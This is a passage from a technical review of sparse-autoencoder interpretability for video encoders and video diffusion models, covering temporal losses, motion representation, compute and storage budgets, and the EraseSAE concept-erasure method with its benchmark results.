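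| Separate | 0.318 | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 0.418 | 0.306 | 18.3% |
| Temporal, nested | 0.334 | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Separate, nested | 0.310 | 0.358 | 19.7% |
| Temporal, nested, chosen for steadiness | 0.281 | 0.462 | 20.0% |

At the lowest contrastive weight, all versions explained between 31% and 42% of the variance. Only the version in the last row was steadier than DINOv2, but it explained 38% less variance than the ordinary dictionary. Nesting seems to matter more than the choice of pairs, since the temporal loss alone raised the correlation only from 0.277 to 0.299. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because results varied by up to 0.3 points between training runs.

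A dictionary can become steadier by using the same features for the same content, which is the aim, or by no longer representing content that changes. The second also lowers the explained variance, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the first.

The benefit of the temporal loss also depends on the encoder and the layer. At layer 7 of DINOv2, the loss cut action accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. In VideoMAE it made little difference at any of the three layers tested, perhaps because VideoMAE's training already makes its activations coherent over time. The dependence on layer matters for video generators, where the middle layers are the natural place to start.

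The researchers attribute the flicker to TopK's hard cut-off and tried two softer rules that let features fade out gradually. One of them, sparsemax, reached 19.8% accuracy, but its R² fell to −0.32, which is worse than replacing every activation with the average. A TopK dictionary with the same contrastive loss had an R² of 0.309.

### Classification and retrieval

The separate loss at a high weight gave the best action accuracy, 21.3%. That is 3.9 points above DINOv2's own activations, but the ordinary dictionary alone gains 1.7 points over them. A control with random, frozen decoder directions reached 19.6%, about the same as a trained dictionary's 19.7%. Classification can therefore improve without meaningful decoder directions, which is consistent with Korznikov and colleagues' warnings, based on random baselines for language models.

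On Kinetics-400 the dictionary made classification worse. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal loss brought it back only to 30.5%.

The gain in text-to-video retrieval is much larger. The test used descriptions of actions as search queries and a linear map fitted from the video features to CLIP's text vectors. The first result was correct 4.6% of the time with DINOv2's activations and 13.0% with the ordinary dictionary. The gain comes from using a dictionary rather than from making its features steady, since the temporal loss added only 0.1 points and, on VideoMAE, the raster loss lowered the score from 25.6% to 25.1%.

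The gain may not come mainly from interpretable features either, because the dictionary gives the linear map eight times as many inputs. When the researchers turned the features back into 768-number reconstructions, the score was only 5.4%. They take the improvement over 4.6% as evidence that sparse decomposition itself helps, but that improvement is less than a tenth of the full gain.

Contrastive training concentrated the information about actions. Setting the classifier's ten most important features to zero lowered its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9% with the temporal loss, but only from 19.1% to 18.1% with the ordinary dictionary. Removing ten random features had almost no effect. However, removing 100 of the most important features lowered accuracy less than removing ten did, to 16.1%. The test changes only what the classifier receives, so it doesn't show that the encoder uses these features.

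### A biased score for monosemanticity

The study also found that the usual monosemanticity score can be biased. The score uses an encoder to measure how similar a feature's activating images are. If the dictionary was trained on that same encoder's activations, the score favors its features, because images that are close together in the encoder's activation space tend to activate the same features. When the researchers used CLIP as an independent encoder, the features of DINOv2 and VideoMAE scored as equally monosemantic. Comparisons of dictionaries for different video generators should likewise use an encoder unrelated to any of the generators.

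Raster dictionaries had the highest monosemanticity scores, and their features also matched actions most consistently. Even so, their top 50 features had an average purity of only 1.74 out of 8 clips, compared with 1.36 for the ordinary dictionary. If purity is the number of clips that share the most common action, its minimum is 1, which means that few of these features correspond to a single action.

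### Separating what is predictable from what is new

A contrastive loss asks features to stay the same. Lubana and colleagues instead let the dictionary predict part of each activation from what came before. Their method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits an activation in a language model into two parts that share one set of directions D:

$$x_t = D\,z_t^{\text{pred}} + D\,z_t^{\text{new}}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part as a weighted mixture of codes for earlier tokens. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder then encodes the remainder, which is the only part that has to be sparse. Yeung and colleagues use a related idea across denoising steps and train their dictionary on the error of a linear prediction.

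On Gemma 2 2B, the split matched the difference between slow and fast content well. Lubana and colleagues divided the activations into slowly and quickly changing halves and measured how closely each code resembled them, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Code | Similarity to the slow half | Similarity to the fast half |
|---|---|---|
| TopK dictionary | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
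| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events, while ordinary dictionaries mostly grouped tokens by word. But the predictable part isn't sparse, so it can't be read as a short list of features. In video, it might also include steady motion. If attention can copy the code for a hand from the patch where the hand was one frame earlier, the hand's arrival at the next patch is predictable.

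Luo and colleagues use a simpler mechanism, in which each feature j learns how long to persist:

$$h_{j,t} = \lambda_j\, h_{j,t-1} + (1 - \lambda_j)\, a_{j,t}$$

Here a is the sparse activation for the current token, and the decoder uses the running value h. With a persistence λ of 0.9, an activation of 10 that occurs once contributes 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. After training, most features were fast and a few were very slow. The persistence values add about 16,000 parameters, one per feature, compared with about a billion for the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis, and the method reconstructed activations more accurately. If it were applied to one patch of a video, however, h would still contain a trace of the hand after the hand had left the patch.

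Another option is to stabilise only which features are active, not how strongly they are active. *LpWM* (2026), a study of sparse representations in models that predict future frames, includes a loss equal to one minus the share of active features that two neighbouring frames have in common. This loss would still penalise the change in active features when a hand enters the frame.

### Does steadiness hide motion?

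The temporal loss compares the same patch in neighbouring frames, so it assumes that the patch still shows the same thing. The researchers acknowledge this and think camera movement explains the weaker results on Kinetics-400. They suggest using optical flow, an estimate of where each point moves, to pair the right patches, though this would make the method depend on another model.

Moving objects also break the assumption. Suppose a hand crosses a row of eight patches, one per frame, while a cup stands still beside them. The cup's feature stays constant, but the hand's feature switches on or off 14 times across the eight patches, and the loss penalises each switch as if it were flicker. In the 81-frame Wan clip described earlier, a hand that took the whole clip to cross the picture would move 2.6 patches between consecutive latent frames, so the loss would rarely compare the same part of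 the hand in both frames.

Researchers have known for years that video encoders can fail to capture motion. *Time-Equivariant Contrastive Video Representation Learning* (2021) warns that training a representation to stay the same over time could make it ignore a video's dynamics. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), encoders were trained on clips of three dots, one of which stood still. Two methods that predict representations instead of pixels captured only that dot.

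*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li et al., 2026) shows the same effect in the video game Pong. One such encoder represented the slowly changing scoreboard almost perfectly, with an error of 0.003, but its error for the ball was 0.999, where 1 means it had learned nothing. Tuning the training settings lowered the ball's error to 0.163, but similar tuning failed to recover several moving objects in two other games. The paper adds a loss that requires the codes of two neighbouring frames to predict an encoding of the difference between the frames. With this loss, the ball's error fell to 0.005 and the scoreboard's stayed low, at 0.004.

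The choice of tokens used for contrast also matters. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added a fixed noise pattern to each clip of a moving dot or a swinging pendulum. When the contrast came from other clips, the encoder could tell clips apart by their noise alone, and its information about the movement fell towards the level of random guessing. The encoder recovered the movement when the contrast came from other moments in the same clip, which all had the same noise. Contrast within a clip works only if the clip shows a wide enough range of positions.

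A dictionary is less vulnerable than these encoders because it must also reconstruct the activations. In the three-dot test, a method based on reconstruction captured both the stationary dot and a moving one. But this protection weakens as λ rises. One could also apply the loss to only part of the dictionary, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their high-level features and *EraseSAE* does with the features that represent the scene.

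Some information about motion may also be steady across frames. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two large video encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. The direction of a moving ball became readable about a third of the way through the network, after which many patches carried it redundantly. If a hand moves steadily to the right, a feature for that direction could stay active at the same patch throughout, and a contrastive loss would favour it. The loss would still penalise features that represent brief events, such as a collision or a sudden turn.

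A single feature for "moving right" may not exist. Joseph and colleagues needed 40 to 50 independent directions in activation space to account for all the readable information about a ball's direction of motion. Changing one of them left the decoded direction of motion more than 80 degrees from the target, while changing all of them brought it within half a degree. They caution that diffusion models may organise motion differently.

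The April study can't settle the question, because most of its results come from DINOv2, which encodes each frame separately. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that a single frame can't convey an object's instantaneous velocity, whatever the encoder. A DINOv2 feature can respond to a hand in a pushing pose, but not to how fast the hand moves, so the features contained no direct representation of velocity for the loss to suppress. VideoMAE is a better test, but action labels are a weak measure of motion. Joseph and colleagues note that frame-level information or short-range cues could in principle be enough to predict the action labels in SSv2.

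A more direct test would be to train linear classifiers to predict speed and direction from the features of VideoMAE dictionaries trained with and without the contrastive loss. Such classifiers can work on video encoders; in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), one using V-JEPA's activations was correct on 87% of questions about the ratio of two speeds. If accuracy on speed fell as the features became steadier, the loss would be removing information about motion along with the flicker.

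## What does it cost to train a dictionary on video activations?

Training a dictionary for one layer of a video generator takes about as much compute as training one for a large image generator, because an ordinary dictionary handles one token at a time. Generating enough different clips takes the most compute. Saving every activation is impractical, and some methods developed on images scale too poorly with the number of positions to be used unchanged. Unless a source is cited, the estimates below are calculated from published model configurations, not measured.

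### From frames to gigabytes

CogVideoX-5B has 42 layers, and its tokens are vectors of 3,072 numbers, according to Yang and colleagues. Its VAE compresses clips by the same factors as Wan's, so 49 frames at 480 × 720 pixels become 1 + 48/4 = 13 latent frames of 60 × 90 positions. With the usual 2 × 2 patches, each latent frame has 30 × 45 = 1,350 tokens, and the clip has 17,550. At two bytes per number, one layer at one denoising step takes up:

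$$17{,}550 \times 3{,}072 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 108 \text{ MB}$$

For a single clip, one layer's activations over 50 steps take up 5.4 GB, and all 42 layers take up 226 GB. Recording both passes of classifier-free guidance would double these figures.

*HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes a larger open model, with 13 billion parameters, 60 blocks and the same width and compression. If the patches are again 2 × 2, a 129-frame clip at 720 × 1280 has 33 latent frames of 45 × 80 tokens, or 118,800 tokens in total. *Compact Attention* (2025) gives 127,000 tokens for the same model at 768 × 1280, which is consistent with that patch size.

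| Model and output | Tokens | Width | One layer, one step | One layer, 50 steps | All layers, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck, one image | 64 | 1,280 | 0.16 MB | 8.2 MB | – |
| Wan2.1-1.3B, 81 frames, 480 × 832 | 32,760 | 1,536 | 101 MB | 5.0 GB | 151 GB |
| CogVideoX-5B, 49 frames, 480 × 720 | 17,550 | 3,072 | 108 MB | 5.4 GB | 226 GB |
| HunyuanVideo, 129 frames, 720 × 1280 | 118,800 | 3,072 | 730 MB | 36.5 GB | 2.2 TB |

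The first row is the layer Yeung and colleagues used for ReSAE. They kept six steps, or about 1 MB per image, and their 52,500 training and validation images took up 48 GiB. Six steps of one CogVideoX layer take up 647 MB per clip, so 52,500 clips would need 34 TB.

### Generating the clips

Yang and colleagues report that CogVideoX-5B takes 113 seconds on one H800 GPU to generate a six-second clip at 480 × 720 in 50 steps. At that speed, generating 52,500 clips would take about 1,650 GPU-hours. Yeung and colleagues needed about 11 GPU-hours to generate their images and extract the activations.

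Larger models are slower still. *CustomX* (2025) reports that a 96-frame 720p clip takes 151 seconds on eight H100s with HunyuanCustom-13B and 182 seconds with Wan2.2-14B. That is 0.34 and 0.40 GPU-hours per clip, so 52,500 clips would take roughly 18,000 and 21,000 GPU-hours.

Generation time grows faster than clip length because attention compares every pair of tokens. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an accelerated version of a newer model generates 121 frames at 720p in 28 seconds and 241 frames in 97 seconds. Sparse attention, which skips some of the pairs, reduces the time for 241 frames to 58 seconds. However, it may also change the activations, so a dictionary trained on them might not describe the full model.

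### Training the dictionary

For a dictionary with m features and activations of width d, the encoder and decoder each need about 2dm operations per token. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many again, so the total is:

$$3 \times (2dm + 2dm) = 12\,dm$$

Training takes 1.8 billion operations per token with the 49,152 features that *DifFRACT* used at the same width of 3,072. For the 256 million tokens that *DifFRACT* used, the total is 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 80 minutes on a GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. A TopK dictionary can need fewer operations, because only the active features contribute to the reconstruction.

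Computing an activation takes more compute than training the dictionary on it. A pass through CogVideoX-5B takes about 10 billion operations per token for the weights and another 9 billion for attention, roughly ten times as many as training on that token once. If researchers keep only one token in a hundred, generating the activations takes about a thousand times as much compute as training. Shabalin and colleagues suspected a similar bottleneck in FLUX, where sending activations to main memory didn't slow training down.

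These operation counts are a lower limit. By the same formula, the main ReSAE dictionary would take about six minutes to train, even with 30 passes over the data. Yet Yeung and colleagues spent about 672 GPU-hours training all their reported configurations, far more than they spent generating images. They used batches of only 256 trajectories, which probably left much of each GPU idle. Training could also take a substantial share of the budget for researchers who compare many dictionaries on video.

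### Labelling the features

Labelling starts with finding the clips that activate each feature most strongly. Running the trained dictionary on 10,000 new CogVideoX clips would take about 314 GPU-hours, nearly all of it to generate the clips. Storage is less of a problem at this stage, because researchers can save the active features instead of the activations. With 64 active features per token, and six bytes for each feature's index and value, each token takes up 384 bytes instead of 6,144.

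A vision-language model then labels each feature from its clips. With ten clips per feature and one picture per latent frame, labelling all 49,152 features would take 6.4 million pictures, compared with about 490,000 for a dictionary trained on images. Labelling a random sample of 1,000 features takes only 130,000 pictures and is enough to estimate what share of the dictionary is interpretable. But most features would then have no label to search, so anyone looking for a particular concept would need another way to find candidates.

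### Why more tokens are not proportionally more data

One CogVideoX clip provides 877,500 tokens over 50 steps, so 292 clips would match the 256 million tokens used to train a FLUX transcoder. *DifFRACT* collected those tokens from about 62,500 images. Training a dictionary on only 292 clips could provide plenty of tokens but cover very few kinds of animal, camera movement or collision.

Most tokens in a clip also resemble others in it. A patch of wall looks much like the patch beside it, and like itself in the next frame. Attention makes tokens more alike, and neighbouring denoising steps add more near-copies. Shabalin and colleagues note that activations at nearby positions in an image are more similar than those of random patches.

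A formula for averages from clustered samples gives an idea of the effect. If n tokens have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about this many independent tokens:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

If the correlation ρ is only 0.01, all 17,550 tokens from one step carry as much information as 99 independent ones, and a random 1% of them (176 tokens) carries as much as 64. Discarding 99% of the tokens therefore loses about a third of the information. The true correlation may be different, and learning a dictionary is harder than estimating an average, but this is still a reason to take a few tokens from many clips.

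Work on faster video generation also suggests a lot of repetition among tokens. *AdaCluster* (2026) sorts queries, the vectors that help determine which other tokens each token attends to, into 65 groups. For a five-second Wan clip at 480 × 832, this is about 500 tokens per group. The method also reuses the group centres from the previous denoising step. But it keeps full attention in 15% of the layers, and tokens with similar queries can still differ in ways that matter to a dictionary.

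### Which methods break first

An ordinary dictionary has the same number of parameters however long the clip is. Methods that treat each position separately, or consider pairs of positions, do not scale this well. For the second row of the table, the image generator is FLUX at 512 × 512, and for the other rows it is Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| What the method has to store | Image generator | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
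|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE, separate predictors for every position | 0.5 billion parameters | 830 billion | 5.6 trillion |
| Attribution graph, attention weights of one layer | 0.11 GB | 30 GB | 680 GB |
| ReSAE, predictors shared by all positions | 8 million parameters | 47 million | 47 million |

Storage becomes a problem first for attribution graphs, because doubling the number of tokens quadruples the space needed for the frozen attention weights. Storing them for all 42 layers of CogVideoX would take about 1.3 TB for one denoising step. Researchers could instead store the much smaller query and key vectors and recompute the weights when needed, but this would add computation to every backward pass.

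A CogVideoX graph would also take much longer to compute than a FLUX graph, which takes about 40 minutes. With the same number of layers and backward passes, it would take about eight hours if the work grew in proportion to the number of tokens, and nearly four days if it grew in proportion to the number of token pairs. The limit of 1,000 passes would cover a smaller part of the graph, which would leave more of the target's score in error terms. Merging a feature's nodes across positions before expanding them would save passes, but *DifFRACT* warns that summing contributions across positions can hide cancellations. In a video, a feature might raise the target's score in one frame and lower it in another.

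ReSAE's separate predictors fail for a simpler reason, their size. With a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each of five transitions at each of 17,550 positions, they would have 8.3 × 10¹¹ parameters, more than 160 times as many as CogVideoX-5B itself. Each matrix would also have only one training example per clip. The predictors therefore have to be shared across positions, as they were in ReSAE's experiment on a diffusion transformer. A compromise could be to use a separate set for each latent frame, with 613 million parameters in all. The first latent frame, the only one not compressed in time, would then have its own predictors.

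Even with shared predictors, trajectories have to skip steps. ReSAE's main experiments use half as many features as inputs. At that ratio, a dictionary for six steps of CogVideoX has 340 million parameters, and one for all 50 steps would have 24 billion, because the number of inputs and the number of features both grow with the number of steps.

### Keeping fewer tokens, steps and layers

Sampling tokens reduces storage and training time but not generation time. It works well for an ordinary dictionary, and in TIDE it improved reconstruction. But how researchers choose tokens determines which methods they can use later. ReSAE needs the same positions at every step, contrastive losses need neighbouring tokens, and the convolutional dictionary in EraseSAE needs whole frames.

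Sampling token positions is especially likely to miss small objects. Suppose a ball covers 18 of the 17,550 tokens and the researchers keep 1% of positions. If they draw new positions at each of the 50 steps, they can expect about nine tokens from the ball. If they keep the same positions throughout, to preserve trajectories, they miss the ball in about five clips out of six. Sampling more heavily where the picture changes would help, but the dictionary would then give moving content more weight than it has in the model's activations.

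Yeung and colleagues measured the error from keeping activations from only some denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They replaced each activation with a rescaled copy of the last one they had kept. The relative squared error was 0.048 when they kept every fifth step, 0.142 for every tenth and 0.414 for every twenty-fifth. Activations from the first 10 to 15 steps differed from the rest, while later ones differed from each other mainly in scale.

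Evenly spaced steps may be a poor choice for video. HunyuanVideo's schedule spends most of its steps at high noise. If u is the share of the steps still to come, the share of noise in the latent video is:

$$\text{noise} = \frac{s\,u}{1 + (s - 1)\,u}$$

The developers set s to 7 for 50 steps, so the latent video is still 87.5% noise halfway through. Keeping every tenth step and the last one would give noise levels of 100%, 97%, 91%, 82%, 64% and 12.5%, with a large gap between the last two. Choosing steps by noise level would better cover the formation of fine detail.

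Recording fewer layers saves storage but hardly any generation time, because the model has to run all its layers at each denoising step, so it is efficient to train dictionaries for several layers at once. Researchers who study only one layer can't tell where a feature first appears or whether another layer represents the same concept more clearly.

### Training from a streaming buffer

A streaming buffer avoids storing a full dataset. *DifFRACT* filled a buffer with a million pairs of inputs and outputs for each transcoder, trained on them, emptied the buffer and repeated this 256 times. At two bytes per number, a buffer takes up about 12 GB, compared with 3.1 TB for all the pairs. Training six transcoders together took about ten hours on one H100.

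With video, the buffer can fill up before it contains enough variety, because a million tokens come from little more than one CogVideoX clip, compared with about 244 FLUX images. Keeping 1% of the tokens from each pass would spread the buffer over 114 clips. Filling it 256 times would then take about 29,000 clips and 920 GPU-hours.

GPU memory is manageable at moderate resolution. CogVideoX-5B uses 26 GB to generate a clip at 480 × 720, and a dictionary of 302 million parameters needs about 5 GB with standard 32-bit training, plus memory for each batch. At 768 × 1360, generation uses 76 GB, which leaves almost no room for dictionaries on an 80 GB GPU.

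The drawback is that the activations are gone after training. Researchers have to generate the clips again to try another sparsity setting, or to retrain from different random weights and see which features reappear, unless they train all the versions at the same time. Training two or three extra dictionaries during the first run would take little compute compared with generating the clips.

### Cheaper sources of activations

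Generating clips with 10 denoising steps instead of 50 produces about five times as many per GPU-hour, and so more variety for the same number of tokens. The network's weights don't change, but picture quality may fall, and the noise levels between the 10 steps are missing.

Distilled models save more compute but have different weights. A distilled copy of HunyuanVideo, trained to reproduce the guided prediction in one pass, generates video about 1.9 times as fast as the original. Using a single pass also removes the choice between prompted and unprompted activations. Features from a distilled image generator worked in the original model, SDXL, but no one has shown such transfer for video, so any finding would need to be checked on the original model.

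Collecting activations from real clips with added noise takes even less compute, because the network needs only one pass per clip at each noise level. Huang and colleagues did this with photographs for TIDE. At the 2.11 seconds per pass that Yang and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B, 50,000 clips at one noise level each would take 29 GPU-hours, plus the time to compress them with the VAE. Researchers studying a middle layer could also stop each pass halfway, which is impossible during generation.

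Noised clips are also what the network was trained on, and researchers can choose footage in which they know an object's speed. But they don't contain the model's own mistakes, such as a hand that gains a finger or a ball that passes through a table. They also don't form a true denoising trajectory, because the network's prediction at one step doesn't affect its input at the next. They are a good source for a first dictionary, but researchers would then have to test it on generated clips.

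Pooling neighbouring tokens is the riskiest of these savings. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of patches cuts storage to a quarter, but if a block covers the point where a hand meets a cup, its average contains both at reduced strength, and the dictionary needs more active features to describe it. Pooling over time can erase movement. If a hand moves from the left patch to the right one between two frames, the average over both patches and both frames is the same as for a hand moving the other way, except for any information about direction that the network has already encoded in the tokens.

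### A budget for one layer

To train a trajectory dictionary on a middle layer of CogVideoX-5B, researchers could generate 20,000 clips and save the activations at 176 fixed positions in each clip at six denoising steps. This would give 3.5 million trajectories, slightly more than Yeung and colleagues had, and take up 130 GB. Generating the clips would take about 630 GPU-hours. Using real clips with noise added at six levels would reduce this to about 70 GPU-hours, but the dictionary would no longer learn from actual denoising trajectories.

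A dictionary for a narrow purpose can take far fewer resources to train. *EraseSAE* trained on eight A100s and used only 400 training prompts for one of its erasure tasks. That may be enough to find one known concept, but a general search for features of motion needs clips with many objects, speeds and camera angles.

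## What have dictionaries found inside video generators?

Dictionaries trained on video generators have located things people can name, such as nudity and the faces of five public figures. No published dictionary appears to have isolated a feature for speed, direction of motion or gravity in a video generator, although simpler methods can read all three from such models' activations. Most of the evidence on dictionaries comes from one paper, *EraseSAE*, published in September 2026. Its researchers, at the University of Science and Technology of China and the company HiDream.ai, knew of no earlier dictionary on a text-to-video diffusion model. They wanted to stop these models from generating chosen concepts, and this aim determined much of what their dictionary could find.

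### A dictionary with two branches

The group worked with CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. In each model, it looked for a layer that represents the target concept strongly but has little effect on the clip's overall structure, and trained on that layer's activations.

The sparse autoencoder in *EraseSAE* puts the tokens of each frame back into their grid and encodes them with two-dimensional convolutions. Each activation value therefore depends on a small neighbourhood of patches, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each token separately. The frames are folded into the batch, so a clip with 13 latent frames becomes 13 separate images and no convolution covers two frames. The dictionary can still pick up information about time, but only if the generator's attention has already added it to individual tokens.

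The dictionary has two branches with separate encoders and decoders. The context branch is meant to represent the scene, and the concept branch is meant to represent whatever the researchers want to erase. Before training starts, they divide the concept branch into blocks of features, one block for each target concept. The reconstruction adds the two branches together:

$$\hat{X} = X_{\text{ctx}} + X_{\text{cpt}} + b, \qquad X_{\text{ctx}} = D_{\text{ctx}} * f_{\text{ctx}}, \qquad X_{\text{cpt}} = D_{\text{cpt}} * f_{\text{cpt}}$$

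Here X_ctx and X_cpt are the outputs of the two branches, D is a branch's decoder, f contains that branch's activation values, * is convolution and b is a learned offset. Each feature, or channel, has one value for every patch in the frame. To enforce sparsity, each branch ranks its features by their highest value in the frame, keeps the top K and sets the rest to zero at every patch.

Suppose K is 1, a bird feature scores 5 at one patch and 0 elsewhere, and a sky feature scores 3 everywhere. Ranking features by their peak score keeps only the bird feature, although the sky fills the picture. An ordinary TopK dictionary would use the bird feature at one patch and the sky feature at all the others. Ranking by peak score helps keep features for small objects, but all the objects in a crowded frame have to share the same K features.

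### The five losses

Training requires a map of where the concept appears. To make it, the group averages the generator's attention weights between the video tokens and the words for the concept over several layers, then applies a threshold. The resulting mask M_tgt is 1 on the target area, and M_bg is 1 on the background. Nobody has to outline the concept by hand, but the training uses its name as supervision from the start.

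The first two losses divide the work between the branches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctx}} = \lambda_{\text{bg}} \frac{\lVert M_{\text{bg}} \odot (X_{\text{ctx}} - X) \rVert_2^2}{\sum M_{\text{bg}}} + \lambda_{\text{tgt}} \frac{\lVert M_{\text{tgt}} \odot X_{\text{ctx}} \rVert_2^2}{\sum M_{\text{tgt}}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cpt}} = \lambda_{\text{cpt}} \frac{\lVert M_{\text{tgt}} \odot (X_{\text{ctx}} + X_{\text{cpt}} - X) \rVert_2^2}{\sum M_{\text{tgt}}}$$

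X is the activation minus its running average. If X is 3 at a background patch and 4 at a target patch, both losses are zero when the context branch outputs 3 at the background patch and 0 at the target patch, and the concept branch outputs 4 at the target patch. The concept branch therefore has to reproduce everything in the target area. For nudity, that includes the person's pose and the light on the skin, so some of the concept branch's features may describe what usually surrounds or accompanies the concept.

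A leakage penalty then discourages concept features from responding in the wrong place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{leak}} = \lambda_{\text{leak}} \frac{\lVert P \odot f_{\text{cpt}} \rVert_1}{\sum P}$$

P is 0 for a concept's own features inside its target area and 1 everywhere else, so a feature assigned to Barack Obama adds to the loss if it responds to the background or to Elon Musk.

The temporal loss compares the context features of each frame i with those of the frame before, where Z is a constant:

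$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{temp}} = \lambda_{\text{temp}} \frac{\lVert f_{\text{ctx}}^{\,i} - f_{\text{ctx}}^{\,i-1} \rVert_2^2}{Z}$$

The fifth is the usual auxiliary loss against dead features.

The context branch is meant to capture temporal dynamics, among other things, but the temporal loss penalises it for every change between frames. The loss therefore discourages features that follow moving objects, as do the contrastive losses for video encoders in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

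### From features to a mask

After training, the group picks the features that best identify each concept. For concept c, it averages each feature's activation inside the target area over many clips, which gives μ_c. It compares this with μ_base, the feature's highest average on anything else, whether background or another target concept:

$$S = \mu_c \cdot \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\mu_c + \epsilon}{\mu_{\text{base}} + \epsilon}\right)$$

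The constant ε only prevents division by zero. A feature that averages 4 on Obama and at most 1 on anything else scores 4 × log 4 = 5.5. A feature that averages 1 on Obama and at most 0.1 on anything else is more selective but weaker, and scores 2.3. One that averages 4 on Obama and 5 on Donald Trump scores zero. The group discards features that respond in too few of the concept's clips, takes the highest scorers, and keeps only those from the block of the dictionary it assigned to that concept before training.

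During generation, the method uses the selected features only to mark an area. At each denoising step in a chosen interval, it runs the dictionary on the current activations and makes two maps. One shows where the concept's features are active, and the other shows where the context branch is weak, which should be the foreground. The method multiplies the two maps and applies a threshold to get the mask M_t. The mask can follow the concept as the clip takes shape because it is recalculated at each of these steps.

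Inside the mask, the method pushes the generator's prediction away from the user's prompt and towards a safe alternative:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{pos}} - s\,(\epsilon_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon_{\text{neg}}) \odot M_t$$

Here ε_pos is the noise predicted with the user's prompt, ε_neg is the noise predicted with the safe prompt, and s is the strength. If the two predictions are 1.0 and 0.4, a strength of 1 gives 0.4 inside the mask and a strength of 2 gives −0.2. Outside the mask the prediction stays at 1.0.

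Like the patch replacement of Cassano and colleagues, the method uses the dictionary to find the object and removes it by other means. It never changes a feature or an activation directly, so it avoids the artefacts that strong steering causes in image generators.

### Removing nudity and faces

For nudity, the group tested 100 prompts and ran a detector on each frame of the resulting 32-frame clips. SSIM measures how closely a clip matches the one the unedited model makes, and the object score measures whether the model still draws the objects it should. All figures are percentages, with CogVideoX-5B first and HunyuanVideo second:

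| Method | Nudity rate | SSIM | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 28.25 / 68.13 | – | 79.91 / 83.88 |
| Negative prompt | 27.75 / 57.25 | 47.02 / 47.06 | 75.68 / 87.59 |
| SAFREE (edits the prompt's embedding) | 5.75 / 46.38 | 42.39 / 41.78 | 45.19 / 71.47 |
| T2VUnlearning (fine-tunes the model) | 2.88 / 10.89 | 42.39 / 60.67 | 51.98 / 77.33 |
| *EraseSAE* | 2.62 / 7.13 | 74.99 / 65.69 | 77.80 / 80.61 |

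On CogVideoX, the method's nudity rate is only slightly lower than T2VUnlearning's. If the rate is a share of frames, the difference is about eight frames out of 3,200, or a quarter of one clip. The method's larger advantage on that model is in preserving the original clip, with an SSIM 28 points above the next best method. On HunyuanVideo, the nudity rate is clearly lower, but the gain in SSIM is only five points.

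Negative prompting, which applies guidance to the whole frame, hardly reduced nudity on CogVideoX. *EraseSAE* does much better, probably because its mask allows stronger guidance without ruining the rest of the picture. The mask can't be the direct reason for the improvement, since it only limits where guidance acts.

On a benchmark of adversarial prompts, the nudity rate stayed between 2.6% and 6.8% across both models, lower than with any other method tested. On the image generator FLUX.1 dev, the method also reduced the number of exposed body parts from 605 to 160, while the weight-editing method UCE reduced it to 173.

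Erasure barely slows CogVideoX, from 3.61 to 3.66 seconds per frame. HunyuanVideo slows from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds because it needs an extra pass for the safe prompt.

The group tested the erasure of five public figures with 200 prompts each. After erasure, a face recognition program still identified the erased person 8.0% of the time on CogVideoX and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo. When the group erased one person and generated the other four, the program recognised those four 58.6% of the time on CogVideoX and 61.5% on HunyuanVideo. These retention rates are close to or better than those of the other methods, and even the unedited models often fail to produce a recognisable likeness.

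### How much the dictionary contributes

The group ran its ablations on HunyuanVideo with the nudity prompts:

| Version | Nudity rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Context loss only | 24.50 | 40.12 |
| Adding the concept loss | 10.21 | 43.33 |
| Adding the leakage penalty | 8.09 | 47.37 |
| Adding the temporal loss (full method) | 7.13 | 65.69 |
| Ordinary linear autoencoder | 12.76 | 56.97 |
| Convolutional autoencoder with one branch | 9.06 | 61.37 |
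| Full dictionary, subtracting the concept's features | 51.30 | 62.31 |
| Full dictionary, zeroing all activations inside the mask | 6.56 | 53.51 |

The ordinary linear autoencoder lowers the nudity rate by about 55 points, compared with 61 for the full method. It treats every token separately, so convolutions aren't necessary for locating a concept in a video generator. The convolutions and the second branch mainly make the result cleaner.

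The temporal loss adds 18 points of SSIM, far more than any other loss, even though it acts on features that nobody edits. This is probably because the foreground map comes from the context branch, so a steadier context branch gives a mask that doesn't jump between frames. Anyone looking for motion features, though, would have reason to leave out a loss that steadies features over time.

Subtracting the concept's features hardly works, leaving nudity in 51.3% of frames, possibly because subtraction only switches the features off, whereas SAeUron pushes them to large negative values. Later layers can also bring the concept back, because the prompt's tokens continue to exchange information with the video tokens. Either way, the full method's low nudity rates are weak evidence about whether the generator depends on these features.

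The ablations also leave out an important comparison with guidance confined by the attention maps alone. The dictionary learns its masks from these maps, so if they worked equally well, it would add little beyond its readable features. There is some reason to doubt that attention is a reliable guide. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared the patches that received the most attention in I-JEPA, a model that predicts missing parts of images, with the patches that most affected its prediction. In three of four layers, the two rankings were essentially unrelated. But finding the patches that match a word is an easier task, and the attention maps were evidently good enough to train a useful dictionary.

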